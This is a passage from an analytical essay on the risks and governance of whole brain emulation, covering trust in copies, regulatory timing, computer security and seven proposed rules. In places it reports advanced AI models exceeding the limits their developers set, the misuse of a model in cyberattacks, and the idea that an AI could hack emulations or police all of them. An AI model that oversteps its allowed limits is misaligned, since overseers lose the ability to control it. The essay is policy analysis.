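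| 100,000 copies each of ten people | Usually none, otherwise 100,000 or more | About 1 in 95 | Practically zero |
| A million copies of one person | None or all | About 1 in 940 | About 1 in 940 |

The average number of dangerous officers is the same in every row. When the officers are a million different people, the honest ones vastly outnumber the dangerous ones and can arrest them. But if every officer is a copy of one person, a single mistake in the test fills every post with a dangerous officer, so there are no honest officers to arrest them.

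Copying one person is sometimes safer than using a million different people. If each officer guarded a virus that could kill millions, even one dangerous officer would be too many. A million different people would almost certainly include one, whereas copies of a single person would have only a 1 in 940 chance of including any. But if abuse required thousands of officers to cooperate, as a coup would, a million different people would be far safer.

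Copying ten people looks like a reasonable compromise, but the figures hold only if mistakes in judging each person are independent. A test that charming frauds can fool might let several through. Using different examiners and tests for each candidate would reduce that danger.

### After the first day

Even if the government chose well, the test would show only what DigiDave was like when he took it. Salamon and Shulman's lead-time example requires values to last for up to 4,000 subjective years, and no human has lived even 130. The talk itself describes emulation as an unstable stage that would lead to something else and, like Shulman's paper on superorganisms, warns that competition could erode values.

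The experience of isolated crews gives some idea of the problem. In 2010 and 2011 six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow to simulate a journey to Mars. Mathias Basner and colleagues (2014) found that two of the six showed no behavioural disturbance or distress, but another reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks. The crew reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. A team of fast emulations would be similarly isolated, because people outside would seem to answer so slowly. Its members might stay on good terms with one another but come to resent the people they worked for.

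Restarting the team from a saved state would undo any change in its values, but the new copies would have only their predecessors' notes to work from. On a long project, they would spend more and more of the time between restarts reading those notes, or would have to trust summaries by copies whose values had already changed.

Salamon warns that emulations could quickly become inhuman once someone began to edit them. She says a human brain looks like "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a change in one place has unexpected effects elsewhere. The LessWrong author adds that small chemical changes already alter personality, and that making someone much cleverer would be a far larger intervention.

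Dearnaley fears a race in which emulations upgrade themselves and the winner dominates everyone else, including the other emulations. He argues that if the winner had Stalin's morals, even other emulations that had made themselves far cleverer than any human would be helpless against it.

A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggests using the same tools to make emulations safer. The commenter thinks researchers who could read and change every part of an emulated brain might produce something more trustworthy than an unfamiliar artificial network. The commenter calls the idea dystopian, but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake. Editing the emulation would wrong it, and enough editing would also remove the familiarity that was the main reason to trust it. The researchers would then have a new kind of mind that they could judge only by testing, as they judge AI systems now.

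### Compared with AI systems

People have long experience of human greed, vanity and loyalty, and have designed courts, audits and elections to cope with them. They have far less experience of AI systems. But the humans they have dealt with live at normal speed, exist in only one copy, and are surrounded by others who can stop them. That experience would be most useful for an emulation in an ordinary job and least useful for one with a million copies and no equals.

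The LessWrong author argues that AI models have a different advantage, because researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing such models. An operator could record every simulated neuron in an emulation, but the record would not explain what the emulation believed or intended.

Some of the usual worries about AI also apply to emulations. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects the first artificial minds to be tangled, with no separate component that holds their goals. Their final goals would depend on how they resolved their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem to be like that too.

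Inspection and testing have not made AI systems trustworthy. By 2026 developers had caught advanced models going beyond the limits set for them, even after extensive testing. These failures are a reason not to trust the models, but developers can also study and correct them. No emulation exists yet, so their lack of recorded failures is not evidence that they would be trustworthy.

Morality also limits how thoroughly anyone could test an emulation. The more closely DigiDave resembles Dave, the more reason there is to trust him, but the stronger his claim not to be deceived, reset or observed in private. An AI system might have such claims too, though nobody can support them by pointing to a human original.

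Dearnaley concludes that AI should come before emulation, because only a well-aligned AI more intelligent than any emulation could police them all. Engineers might design an AI without self-interest, whereas emulations would start out with it and would have to agree to have it removed. He considers emulation without such an AI more dangerous than AI without emulation. His solution assumes that somebody has already learned to build an AI that deserves absolute power, and until somebody has, the AI would be no more trustworthy than the emulations it policed.

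If the aim is only to have a trusted human supervise AI systems, using a living person is easier than making an emulation. The LessWrong author points out that living people with good AI tools could do the job, and sees little extra political legitimacy in adding emulations. A living supervisor would be slower than an emulation, though perhaps only by a factor of five, and would cost far less. Her colleagues could also rely on what they already know of her character, without depending on the quality of a scan.

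## Why the political response may come late

The safeguards discussed so far, such as limits on copying and protection from deletion, would be easiest to introduce while emulations were few and expensive, but governments often act later than that. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can still change how it develops, but knows too little about the likely harm to justify interfering. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

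The effects of a new technology are hard to predict early because it can still take many forms. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, they become evident only as people build the technology into products and use those products on a large scale. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, for instance, notes that if emulations all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson suggests they might, a few big bombs could destroy the entire population. Nobody can tell yet whether that danger is real, because it depends on where companies will put their data centres.

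Some writers conclude that regulators should start early. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post that criticises this view, quotes John Frank Weaver, who wanted governments to regulate AI "early and often", and the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who thought it better to manage a technology "upstream" than after something has gone wrong. Their advice addresses only half of the dilemma, because a regulator who starts before the technology exists may forbid the wrong thing.

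### A cloning law and an age limit

Britain legislated on human cloning in 1990, six years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Parliament acted six years after an official inquiry had reported, and the law also set up a licensing authority for embryo research that still exists. Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma* therefore seems too harsh when it calls the ban hasty and says it looked foolish in retrospect. But the ban's wording did not cover the method used to make Dolly. It prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, whereas Dolly's makers put an adult cell's nucleus into an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo.

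The law also defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 a judge therefore ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, and higher courts later overruled the judge. The second law could pass so quickly because almost nobody wanted cloned babies, no company was selling them, and there were no cloned people for it to harm.

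Governments, by contrast, were slow to regulate social media. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, but Britain did not pass its Online Safety Act until 2023, and Australia began to enforce a minimum age of 16 only in December 2025. Waiting made control harder, because by then billions of people used these services and enforcing an age limit meant checking the ages of adults as well as children. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, so the delay did not supply all the knowledge expected from it.

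Emulation is now at the stage cloning was at in 1990, with no customers and no emulated people. American legislators have already run into the reverse of the British drafting problem. Some state laws that deny personhood to AI would also cover emulations, which legislators did not have in mind.

### Whether emulation fits the dilemma

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. For emulation, the assumption about knowledge is the weakest, because much of what matters is already clear. An emulation is software, so its operator can copy, pause or delete it. Lawyers can work out today what should happen if someone starts a thousand copies of Dave.

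Even after emulations had become common, governments might still not know whether they are conscious. No test of behaviour can show this, so a government that waited for proof could wait forever. Schons points out that scientists do not yet understand how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness, and he hopes that brain models will help them find out. If the models do help, regulators would get some of their best evidence from the experiments they might want to restrict.

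The assumption about power is that a mature technology is hard to control. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that Collingridge found in inflexible technologies such as nuclear power and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An emulation project would have most of these features at first, but its computers would not be specialised. If a government banned emulation, the owner of 20,000 chips could rent them out for other work the next day, whereas the owner of a nuclear power station has no other use for the reactor.

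The emulations themselves would be a far greater obstacle to reversing course because, unlike reactors, they might object to being shut down. If a government changed its mind after companies had started 5,000 emulations, it would have to keep running them, store them or delete them, and they might have friends, lawyers and perhaps votes. Storage would be the least bad way to correct a mistake because it could be reversed, but for an emulation that nobody ever restarted, it would be no better than deletion.

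Experts can also delay a response. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. His laboratory depended on money from the makers of leaded petrol. Emulation research is also a small field, and companies that sold emulated labour might employ many of its leading experts.

### The last obstacle

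An emulation requires a brain scan, knowledge of how neurons respond and change, and enough computing power. How much warning a government gets depends on which of these three comes last.

Suppose the last obstacle is computing power, and laboratories have good scans and good rules but cannot afford to run a human brain emulation. Mouse emulations would come first, because a human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to the number of neurons, and a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, a human emulation would fall to the price of the first affordable mouse emulation about 20 years later. Anyone could track progress toward human emulation by following chip prices. The first human emulations would also run slowly, and there would be few of them.

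If scanning is the last technology to be ready, the size of the scanning project would give governments some warning. By the first section's estimates, scanning a human brain in a year by expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Scanning it in three months would take about four times as many of each. Journalists and intelligence agencies would be very likely to notice such a project, though they might mistake it for medical research. But the computers needed to run emulations would already exist, so as soon as the first scan was complete, its operator could start as many copies of that person as the available chips allowed. The government would have had time to prepare, but it would face the situation in which owning a single loyal emulation gives the most power.

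Governments would have the least warning if the last obstacle to emulation were working out the rules for how connections between neurons change over hours and days. Chips would already be plentiful, and freezers or data archives would already hold scans of many people. Most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so the same rules would work for everyone with small adjustments. If a small team discovered these rules, every adequate scan in storage could become usable within months. Price trends would not predict the timing of such a discovery, and the team might not announce it.

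Computing power is probably no longer the most likely last obstacle to whole brain emulation. At 20,000 chips per emulation, the about 18 million high-end AI chips that existed by the end of 2025 would have been enough to run about 900 emulations. Computing power could still be the last obstacle if an emulation had to reproduce individual molecules. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran a simulation many times with randomly chosen assumptions about detail, funding and progress. The technology that caused the delay varied from run to run. Emulations that arrived early tended to need less detail, while those that arrived late were more likely to be limited by computing power.

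If emulation arrives late, how much warning governments get will depend on what delayed it. They will probably see it coming if it takes until the end of the century because it needs enormous computers. But if the delay is because nobody can work out how neurons learn, emulation could arrive with very little notice and a great deal of spare hardware.

### Five thousand emulations or five million

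Suppose the world has 100 million chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, as one forecast projects for the end of 2027. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, all the chips together could run 5,000 emulations. A government could keep track of that many by inspecting a few dozen data centres. The table shows what would happen if engineers found ways to run an emulation on fewer of the same chips.

| Gain in efficiency | Chips per emulation | Emulations on 100 million chips | Cost per hour | Memory per connection |
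|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 5,000 | $40,000 | 75 bits |
| 10 times | 2,000 | 50,000 | $4,000 | 7.5 bits |
| 100 times | 200 | 500,000 | $400 | 0.75 bits |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 5 million | $40 | 0.075 bits |

With a thousandfold gain, there could be about as many emulations as people in New Zealand, each costing $40 an hour, a fifth of what a senior professional costs. This would happen without new factories or chips, so officials who counted data centres would not notice the change.

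The last column is a reason to doubt that software alone could go so far. Twenty chips would have less than a tenth of a bit of fast memory for each of the brain's connections, too little even to record whether the connection exists. A program that fits in that memory could not copy the brain connection by connection, so it would have to be a much smaller network trained to imitate a full emulation.

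Such a network might reproduce Dave's next few sentences. Whether it would still think like Dave after a year is much less certain, and engineers might have to run the full emulation for years to train it for that. It also might not strictly count as an emulation. A tenfold gain looks more realistic, though it would already require heavy compression. Larger gains would probably have to wait for better chips, and the years companies take to build and install those would give some warning. But a tenfold gain would turn 5,000 emulations into 50,000, perhaps with one software update.

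### The case for an early arrival

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether any policy could make emulation less likely to end in catastrophe. They concluded that much depends on the order in which research proceeds, and that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. They argued that computers would be slower and more expensive then than later, so the first emulations would change society more gradually.

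If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computing power after a ten-year delay. An emulation that could only just have kept pace with a human before the delay might then start out faster, or in 32 copies. Peter Eckersley, who was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, repeated the argument in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). He also allowed that chips might stop improving before neuroscientists understood the brain well enough, in which case a delay would not make emulations any faster.

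There are good objections to this argument. An early arrival leaves legislators less time to write laws, and hurried researchers might produce damaged emulations. The argument is also weaker than it was in 2014, because investment in AI has since made chips plentiful, so a shortage would no longer slow down an emulation that arrived in the 2030s. It may still partly hold for speed. If communication between chips still limits an emulation to about five times human speed, people would have time to react to early emulations, however many there were.

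Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Once neuroscientists did, operators could start emulations of many people at once, so the initial population would be larger. Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. One advantage is that a varied population would be harder for one person's copies to dominate.

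But scanning first also allows the case with the least warning. Technicians who scan before they know how neurons learn cannot be sure what to record. If a protein they failed to mark turns out to matter, the scan may be useless, and they cannot repeat it because scanning destroyed the brain. The donors would also have agreed to something that nobody could yet describe to them.

### Stolen computing power

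Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that power is easy to steal.

Hackers already steal computing power, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Emulations would make this theft much more valuable. In the 2015 conversation, Eckersley observed that a rich person who leads badly usually cannot build a successful organisation today. An emulation could avoid that problem by staffing the organisation with copies of itself, which would share its goals and need little management. With 1,000 times the resources, it might have 1,000 times the capacity. Someone who seized a rival's data centre could therefore erase the emulations working there and run their own on the same machines. Eckersley also warned that groups of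 emulations that fear one another may have a reason to attack first, and the chance to capture computing power would strengthen that reason.

In the early years, the amount of hardware an emulation needs would give some protection against theft. A thief would need at least 10,000 chips to run one, and the chips' owners would notice the loss. If the number fell to 200, a thief could hide the emulation inside a large data centre. This is another reason to prefer that laws and security come before gains in efficiency.

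Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. They think open technology would be safer if so, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively thought that security was achievable and recommended open science and free software. The field has largely followed this advice so far. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues have published all 24 of their datasets and a cost calculator for emulation projects.

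Since then, AI has changed both attack and defence. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. By its account, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Three months earlier, automated systems in a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA had found 54 flaws planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. AI systems have since become considerably better at such work.

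It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. A defender with good AI tools can repair open code faster, but has to install the repair on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot. The attackers may also have changed. Eckersley and Sandberg were mainly concerned with emulations and people attacking one another, but a commenter in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science fiction forum, suggests that a highly competent AI would find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulation.

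Their advice still seems sound for microscopes, models of flies and methods of testing fidelity, where outside scrutiny exposes mistakes and a thief gains little. A program that can run a human scan is riskier to publish. If it were public, anyone who stole Dave's scan and had enough chips could start DigiDave and do whatever they liked to him. Keeping the program secret would make the stolen scan useless for a while, but it would also give whoever held the program a monopoly.

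### What would give warning

Animal emulations are the clearest sign to watch for. An emulated fly that learned as real flies do would show that researchers had mastered some of the slow rules, which no model yet reproduces. An emulated mouse that remembered a maze the original mouse had learned would show that the whole process, from scan to running program, works for a mammal. On Schons's optimistic timetable, the first human emulation might then still be more than ten years away.

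If AGI arrives first and does the intellectual work, the interval between a successful mouse emulation and a finished human scan could be much shorter, but some steps would still take time. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them, and researchers would probably need at least two batches, one to find the rules and one to check them. Chemically preparing a human brain takes several weeks, even with many robots. The first section's most optimistic total was about six months. In that case, the mouse emulation might come only two to four months before the human scan, although careful builders would probably test monkeys as well.

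The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, so six months would not be enough for similar legislation. Britain's cloning law of 2001 shows that a parliament can act in weeks when its members already agree on what to prohibit. No parliament has reached that kind of agreement on emulation. If a legislature waited for a mouse emulation before it began to discuss copying, voting and deletion, the first human emulations would probably be running before it finished.

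### Why people may ignore it

Emulation sounds like science fiction, and even people who take it seriously describe it cautiously. The notes of Eckersley's conversation describe it as "extremely speculative" and place it among topics that are decades away. Ministers will give priority to current problems, such as a shortage of hospital beds.

Past promises have also made warnings less credible. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The EU's Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 without producing one. An essay in Scientific American argues that hype about brain technology relies on "selective amnesia" about earlier failed promises. Officials who remember those promises may dismiss the next claim even if it is true.

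Eon's virtual fly could have this effect. Writing for the Observer Research Foundation, Ajaykumar treated the demonstration as a breakthrough and an early step towards digitised consciousness. Her call for governments to prepare is reasonable, but the fly is weak evidence for it (see the first section). If officials come to associate "uploading" with videos of this kind, they may see a faithful mouse emulation as just another such video.

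Doubts about whether emulations are conscious would give legislators a respectable reason to wait for more research while the number of emulations grew. A company that sold emulated labour could say that its programs felt nothing and hire philosophers who sincerely agreed, and no experiment could prove it wrong.

Responsibility would also be divided. A health ministry might regulate the scan, a privacy regulator the resulting file and an AI regulator the running program, and each could assume the others were dealing with the person. According to Ajaykumar, the three Indian bodies responsible for computer security, biotechnology and defence research would have to coordinate.

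AI itself may be the biggest distraction. If AGI comes first, human emulation would become feasible during months of upheaval in jobs, weapons and scientific research, when the few officials who understood computing would already be busy. Most voters who heard of a program that claimed to be a person would think of a chatbot, and DigiDave would be treated under a law written for chatbots. Concern about AI could also help. A government that already tracked large stocks of chips and inspected data centres would have some of the means to find emulations, though its inspectors would still need to know that they were looking for people.

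## Rules and research choices proposed in advance

Governments have no emulations to regulate yet, but they and private donors already choose which brain research to fund. They could try to speed up or delay human emulation, or they could leave it alone. Legislators could also agree on some rules now, before any company depends on emulated labour.

### Emulation before AI

The case for hurrying is that emulation might be a safer route to powerful minds than AI. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives reasons adapted from Nick Bostrom. One is that an emulation would have a familiar, human mind. Another is that emulation's arrival should be easier to predict, because researchers will very likely emulate a roundworm before a human being.

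Bostrom himself doubts much of this. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his argument, nobody knows how an edited emulation would behave. He also argues that an emulation might be good enough to earn money without being faithful enough to keep human values, and that those values may not be a desirable template.

Bostrom's main objection, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that emulation might add to the danger from AI rather than replace it. He warns that even if emulation arrived safely, a "second transition" would follow, from emulation to AI, which he considers ultimately the more powerful technology.

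Suppose that building AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that emulation carries 8 per cent. If somebody later builds AI anyway, the total risk is 1 − (1 − 0.08)(1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk from AI in a world that already has emulations. The total stays below 20 per cent only if *r* is below about 13 per cent, so with these invented numbers, emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a third.

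Developing emulations before AI might make the arrival of AI safer. AI would be less of a shock to a society that already contained fast and numerous minds, and emulations cleverer than today's humans might be better at controlling it. The group leading in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. Bostrom thinks emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but finds its effect on the total risk unclear. He sees a better case for promoting emulation if people seem unlikely to learn to control AI by themselves, and if emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time.

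The timing condition now looks hard to meet. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, and many people expect AGI much sooner. Saad, who helped write the story of Emma, once thought emulations might help align AI, but he is now pessimistic, partly because they seem very unlikely to arrive in time. If AI comes first, there is no second transition to fear, but emulations can no longer make the transition to AI safer.

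Some researchers have looked for a faster method. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about one proposal, which its organiser calls "huge if true". The dialogue discusses barcoding as a possible obstacle. Barcoding tags each neuron with its own genetic sequence so that a sequencing machine can help trace the wiring, but it requires infecting a living brain with a virus, and nobody has yet mapped a whole brain this way.

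### How partial emulations could speed up AI

Some opponents of emulation research fear that it would accelerate AI long before it produced a person. Their argument has four premises.

1. Brain science advances piece by piece, so a team able to emulate a whole brain would first be able to emulate parts of one.
2. Some of those parts, especially the rules by which the brain learns, would be useful in AI.
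3. AI companies would get hold of them, because a large project lasting many years could not keep its methods secret.
4. It is much easier to copy something useful from a brain than to copy a whole human character.

If all four are true, a project makes AI more dangerous for most of the time it runs, and compensates for this only if it succeeds completely. For example, a team might emulate a mouse brain as a step towards emulating a human one. An AI company could then enlarge the emulated mouse cortex and train it for commercial work. The resulting system might learn as well as a brain does but lack a human conscience. The team might also use machine learning to fill gaps in its knowledge, which could make the emulation more capable and less human.

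The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, concluded that emulation research might not help AI much. Such research depends more on reproducing the low-level behaviour of neurons than on understanding how they produce intelligence. But as the mouse example shows, an AI company could profit from a component it did not understand.

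A wiring diagram seems less dangerous than a set of learning rules, because it mainly records what an animal has learned and not how it learns. Some people who worry about AI therefore support mapping brains but oppose research on learning rules. The distinction is sensible, but stopping that research would leave emulation without the learning rules, which are what it most lacks.

Companies like those in the third premise can already raise money. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a start-up that wants to build brain-inspired AI models that use less electricity. Bostrom expected something like this, fearing that work on emulation might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates some features of the brain without reproducing any person, and which he considers less safe than other AI.

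### What $100 million would change

The LessWrong author who estimated the cost of running an emulation also estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive if $100 million were invested in emulation research. The author assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days.

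The 3 per cent figure is a judgement. Neuroscience might deserve credit for 20 per cent of the major advances in the history of AI, but almost none in the past five years. The author also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, which would raise the figure to 10 per cent but still give an answer of less than three days.

The weakest assumption is that the money's effect is proportional to its share of spending. Opponents of emulation research can reply that neuroscience has contributed little because nobody has worked out how brains learn, and that money aimed at that problem could matter far more. The money would have to be about 40 times as effective as the author assumes to bring AGI forward by a month. This is conceivable for a successful project, but unlikely for an average one.

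The investment would not speed up emulation much either. If AGI is ten years away, the author guesses that all the emulation research done before then would save two months of the work that remained afterwards. The $100 million would account for 15 per cent of that saving, or about nine days. They would matter only if governments had halted AI development and the halt was about to collapse.

| Step | Author's estimate |
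|---|---|
| Chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all | 10% |
| Chance that governments could then agree on a worldwide halt to AI | 10% |
| Chance that the nine days would get emulations ready before the halt collapsed | 0.3% |
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they did | 10 percentage points |
| Overall reduction in risk | 3 in a million |

No data support the two 10 per cent figures, and raising both to 30 per cent would multiply the benefit by nine. The author concludes that the investment is probably not cost-effective, but that depends on what else the money could do. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of three in a million is worth about 24,000 lives, at roughly $4,000 each, which would be a good result for a health charity. The author also leaves out the moral status of emulations and any harm they might do, which could easily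 outweigh so small a benefit.

80,000 Hours thinks research on governing emulation could be important, but is unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good. It would favour doing so if other forms of AI looked very dangerous and the research made emulation substantially more likely to come first. Bringing emulation forward by nine days would not meet the second condition. Studying how to govern emulations therefore looks more useful, especially since 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working on it full time.

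### Seven possible rules

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* calls for oversight before the technology needs it. Its published summary covers identity, moral status, fair access and safety, and offers principles of transparency and accountability. A legislature would need more specific rules, such as those in this table.

| Rule | Purpose | Possible enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Review after a successful mouse emulation | To make politicians act before human emulation | Legislature, with a scientific academy |
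| Consent and withdrawal rules for scanning | To stop laboratories from making minds from unwilling people | Ethics committees and courts |
| Fidelity tests before release | To prevent the sale of damaged or dangerous emulations | Licensing authority |
| An advocate for each emulation | To give it someone to complain to | Courts |
| A register of copies | To show who is running, where and for whom | Licensing authority, with inspectors |
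| Secure hosting | To prevent theft, torture and accidental loss | Computer-security regulator |
| A ban on human emulation | To avoid the problems until someone can solve them | Police and customs, under a treaty |

### Before anyone is scanned

80,000 Hours expects worm emulations to give society time to prepare, but its profile does not propose a procedure for using that time. One possibility, inferred from the profile's point, is a review triggered by a mouse emulation. Legislators would have to define success, perhaps using the maze test from the previous section, and let independent scientists judge whether an emulation had met the definition. A company's announcement would be a poor trigger because a start-up looking for investors may claim success too early, and a secretive company may never announce it.

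The main objection is that an emulated mouse might give only two to four months' warning if AI were doing the research. Legislators could reduce this problem by starting to draft rules when an emulated worm or fly learns, and by forbidding anyone to start a human emulation until the review was complete, so that any delay would leave the ban in place.

Shravishtha Ajaykumar has proposed that companies obtain consent before collecting neural data. The broad contract that Dave might sign suggests a further rule, which would require separate consent for scanning a person's brain, storing the file and running it. If someone had agreed only to a scan before dying, the laboratory could keep the file but not run it.

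Withdrawal would be simple before the scan. After a non-destructive scan, Dave could still have the file erased if nobody had run it. Once DigiDave was awake, the decision would belong to him. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) imagine a suffering emulation that asks its operator to stop the program and destroy the back-ups, and compare this to euthanasia. Operators with different moral views might refuse, and so might governments. Even a willing operator could not prove that no other copy of the file existed.

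### Testing an emulation

Linssen and Koene, who both work for Carboncopies, also want a legal minimum standard of fidelity, comparable to a human right. Engineers would first check that the simulated neurons fire in realistic patterns. If the program updates them too rarely, for instance, they may fire in unison when real neurons would not. Examiners would then test the emulation's memory, planning, language and social understanding, and ask about events that only the original would remember. The emulation should match the original rather than score highly, so if Dave is dyslexic, DigiDave should be too.

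The laboratory would have to test Dave before a destructive scan so that it could compare the emulation's results with his. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation immediately after it starts, because waking up as software might itself change a person's goals and personality. But an early test would miss errors that slowly distort mood and learning. At the first section's central estimate, 20 hours of tests would cost $800,000, and six months of observation would cost about $175 million.

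Linssen and Koene describe even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient", and there is no agreement on which tests to include or what scores to require. A more basic objection is that nobody can test an emulation without running it, so if DigiDave fails, a damaged and possibly conscious mind already exists. The licensing authority would then have to decide what to do with him, and storing him until someone could repair the fault seems better than deleting him.

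Linssen and Koene worry that poor people would have to accept cheap emulations that left them mentally impaired. A legal minimum standard would prevent the worst impairments, but it would also raise the price, which might leave those people with no emulation at all.

The standard could also protect other people. At the workshop that Wiley summarised, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, suggested that an emulation might gain some advantage by losing part of its humanity. A company under pressure from competitors might want to sell that version. A test of social understanding might detect the loss.

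### Once it is running

Emma's case suggests that an advocate should come from outside OpenMind, since a welfare officer paid by the company might not oppose it. A court could appoint the advocate, as some courts do for children in custody disputes. The advocate would need the power to inspect the operator's records and to delay a reset or deletion until a judge had heard the case.

An emulation and its advocate would have difficulty talking privately, because an operator could observe the emulation's side of the conversation or later erase the emulation's memory of it. DigiDave, as a competent adult, might also resent having a guardian. He should be able to instruct his advocate as a client instructs a lawyer, and the advocate should make decisions for him only if he is too damaged to make them himself.

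A register of copies seems necessary because courts cannot solve the problems of voting and criminal responsibility without knowing which copy separated from which, and when. Inspectors could probably find running copies as long as each needed at least 10,000 chips. Stored copies would be much easier to hide, since a three-petabyte copy would fit on 150 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, which would not fill a small room. The register would be dangerous, because a thief or a hostile government could use it to find every emulation in the country.

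Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom, and they suggest making virus protection and back-ups a legal right. They also want clear liability when an operator damages an emulation, for example by running it for years at too low a fidelity. Each back-up protects an emulation from a fire in the data centre but gives a thief another file to steal. To reduce that risk, a regulator could require operators to encrypt back-ups and divide the key among several people.

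Linssen and Koene also suggest that an emulation could own the hardware it runs on, just as people own their bodies. But few emulations could afford 20,000 chips. A right to move to another operator would cost less and keep some outside control. For that right to work, regulators would have to stop companies from tying emulations to hardware that only those companies sell.

### A ban

A legal ban would be one way to act on Bradley and Saad's moral presumption against creating minds like Emma. It would be easiest to enforce early, because a project with thousands of microscopes would be hard to hide and there would be no emulations yet for the ban to harm.

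The main objection to a ban is that if only one country imposed it, the work would move elsewhere, perhaps to a country whose government cared less about emulations. A worldwide ban would prevent this, but if it collapsed, emulation would arrive late, which Eckersley and Sandberg consider probably more dangerous. A ban would also deny dying people what they might reasonably regard as a chance of survival.

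A temporary ban on starting human emulations seems easier to defend than a permanent ban on the research. Scientists could continue working with worms, flies and mice, and the legislature could end the ban once a licensing authority, agreed tests and advocates were in place. But without an expiry date or a scheduled review, a temporary ban could easily become permanent through neglect.

### If emulation never comes, or the law is wrong about it

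Some of these rules would be useful even without emulations. Consent rules would protect people with brain implants, and better security would protect hospital records and AI models. Fidelity tests would help scientists tell whether a model of a mouse brain is accurate or only looks impressive in a video. The review and the temporary ban would cost almost nothing while unused. A copy register and a staff of advocates would have no other purpose, so a government could draft those rules but wait to hire anyone until they were needed.

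Mistakes about personhood would be harder to correct, whether a law gave property and votes to programs that feel nothing or left conscious minds open to abuse. Saad fears that if people get the treatment of digital minds wrong, they may also give later AI systems values biased against such minds. He sees no guarantee that anyone would correct those values.

A fidelity test meant for deciding which emulations a company may sell could become the test for which ones have rights. An emulation with a poor memory would then lose its protection, although a human patient with an equally poor memory would keep hers.

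Legislators can avoid much of the danger by regulating operators without deciding what emulations are. They could forbid anyone to start, copy, edit or delete a program made from a human brain scan without a licence, and make testing and secure storage conditions of that licence. DigiDave's operator would have to obey whether or not DigiDave was conscious. Such a law would not by itself let DigiDave sue, so it would also have to allow his advocate to bring a case.
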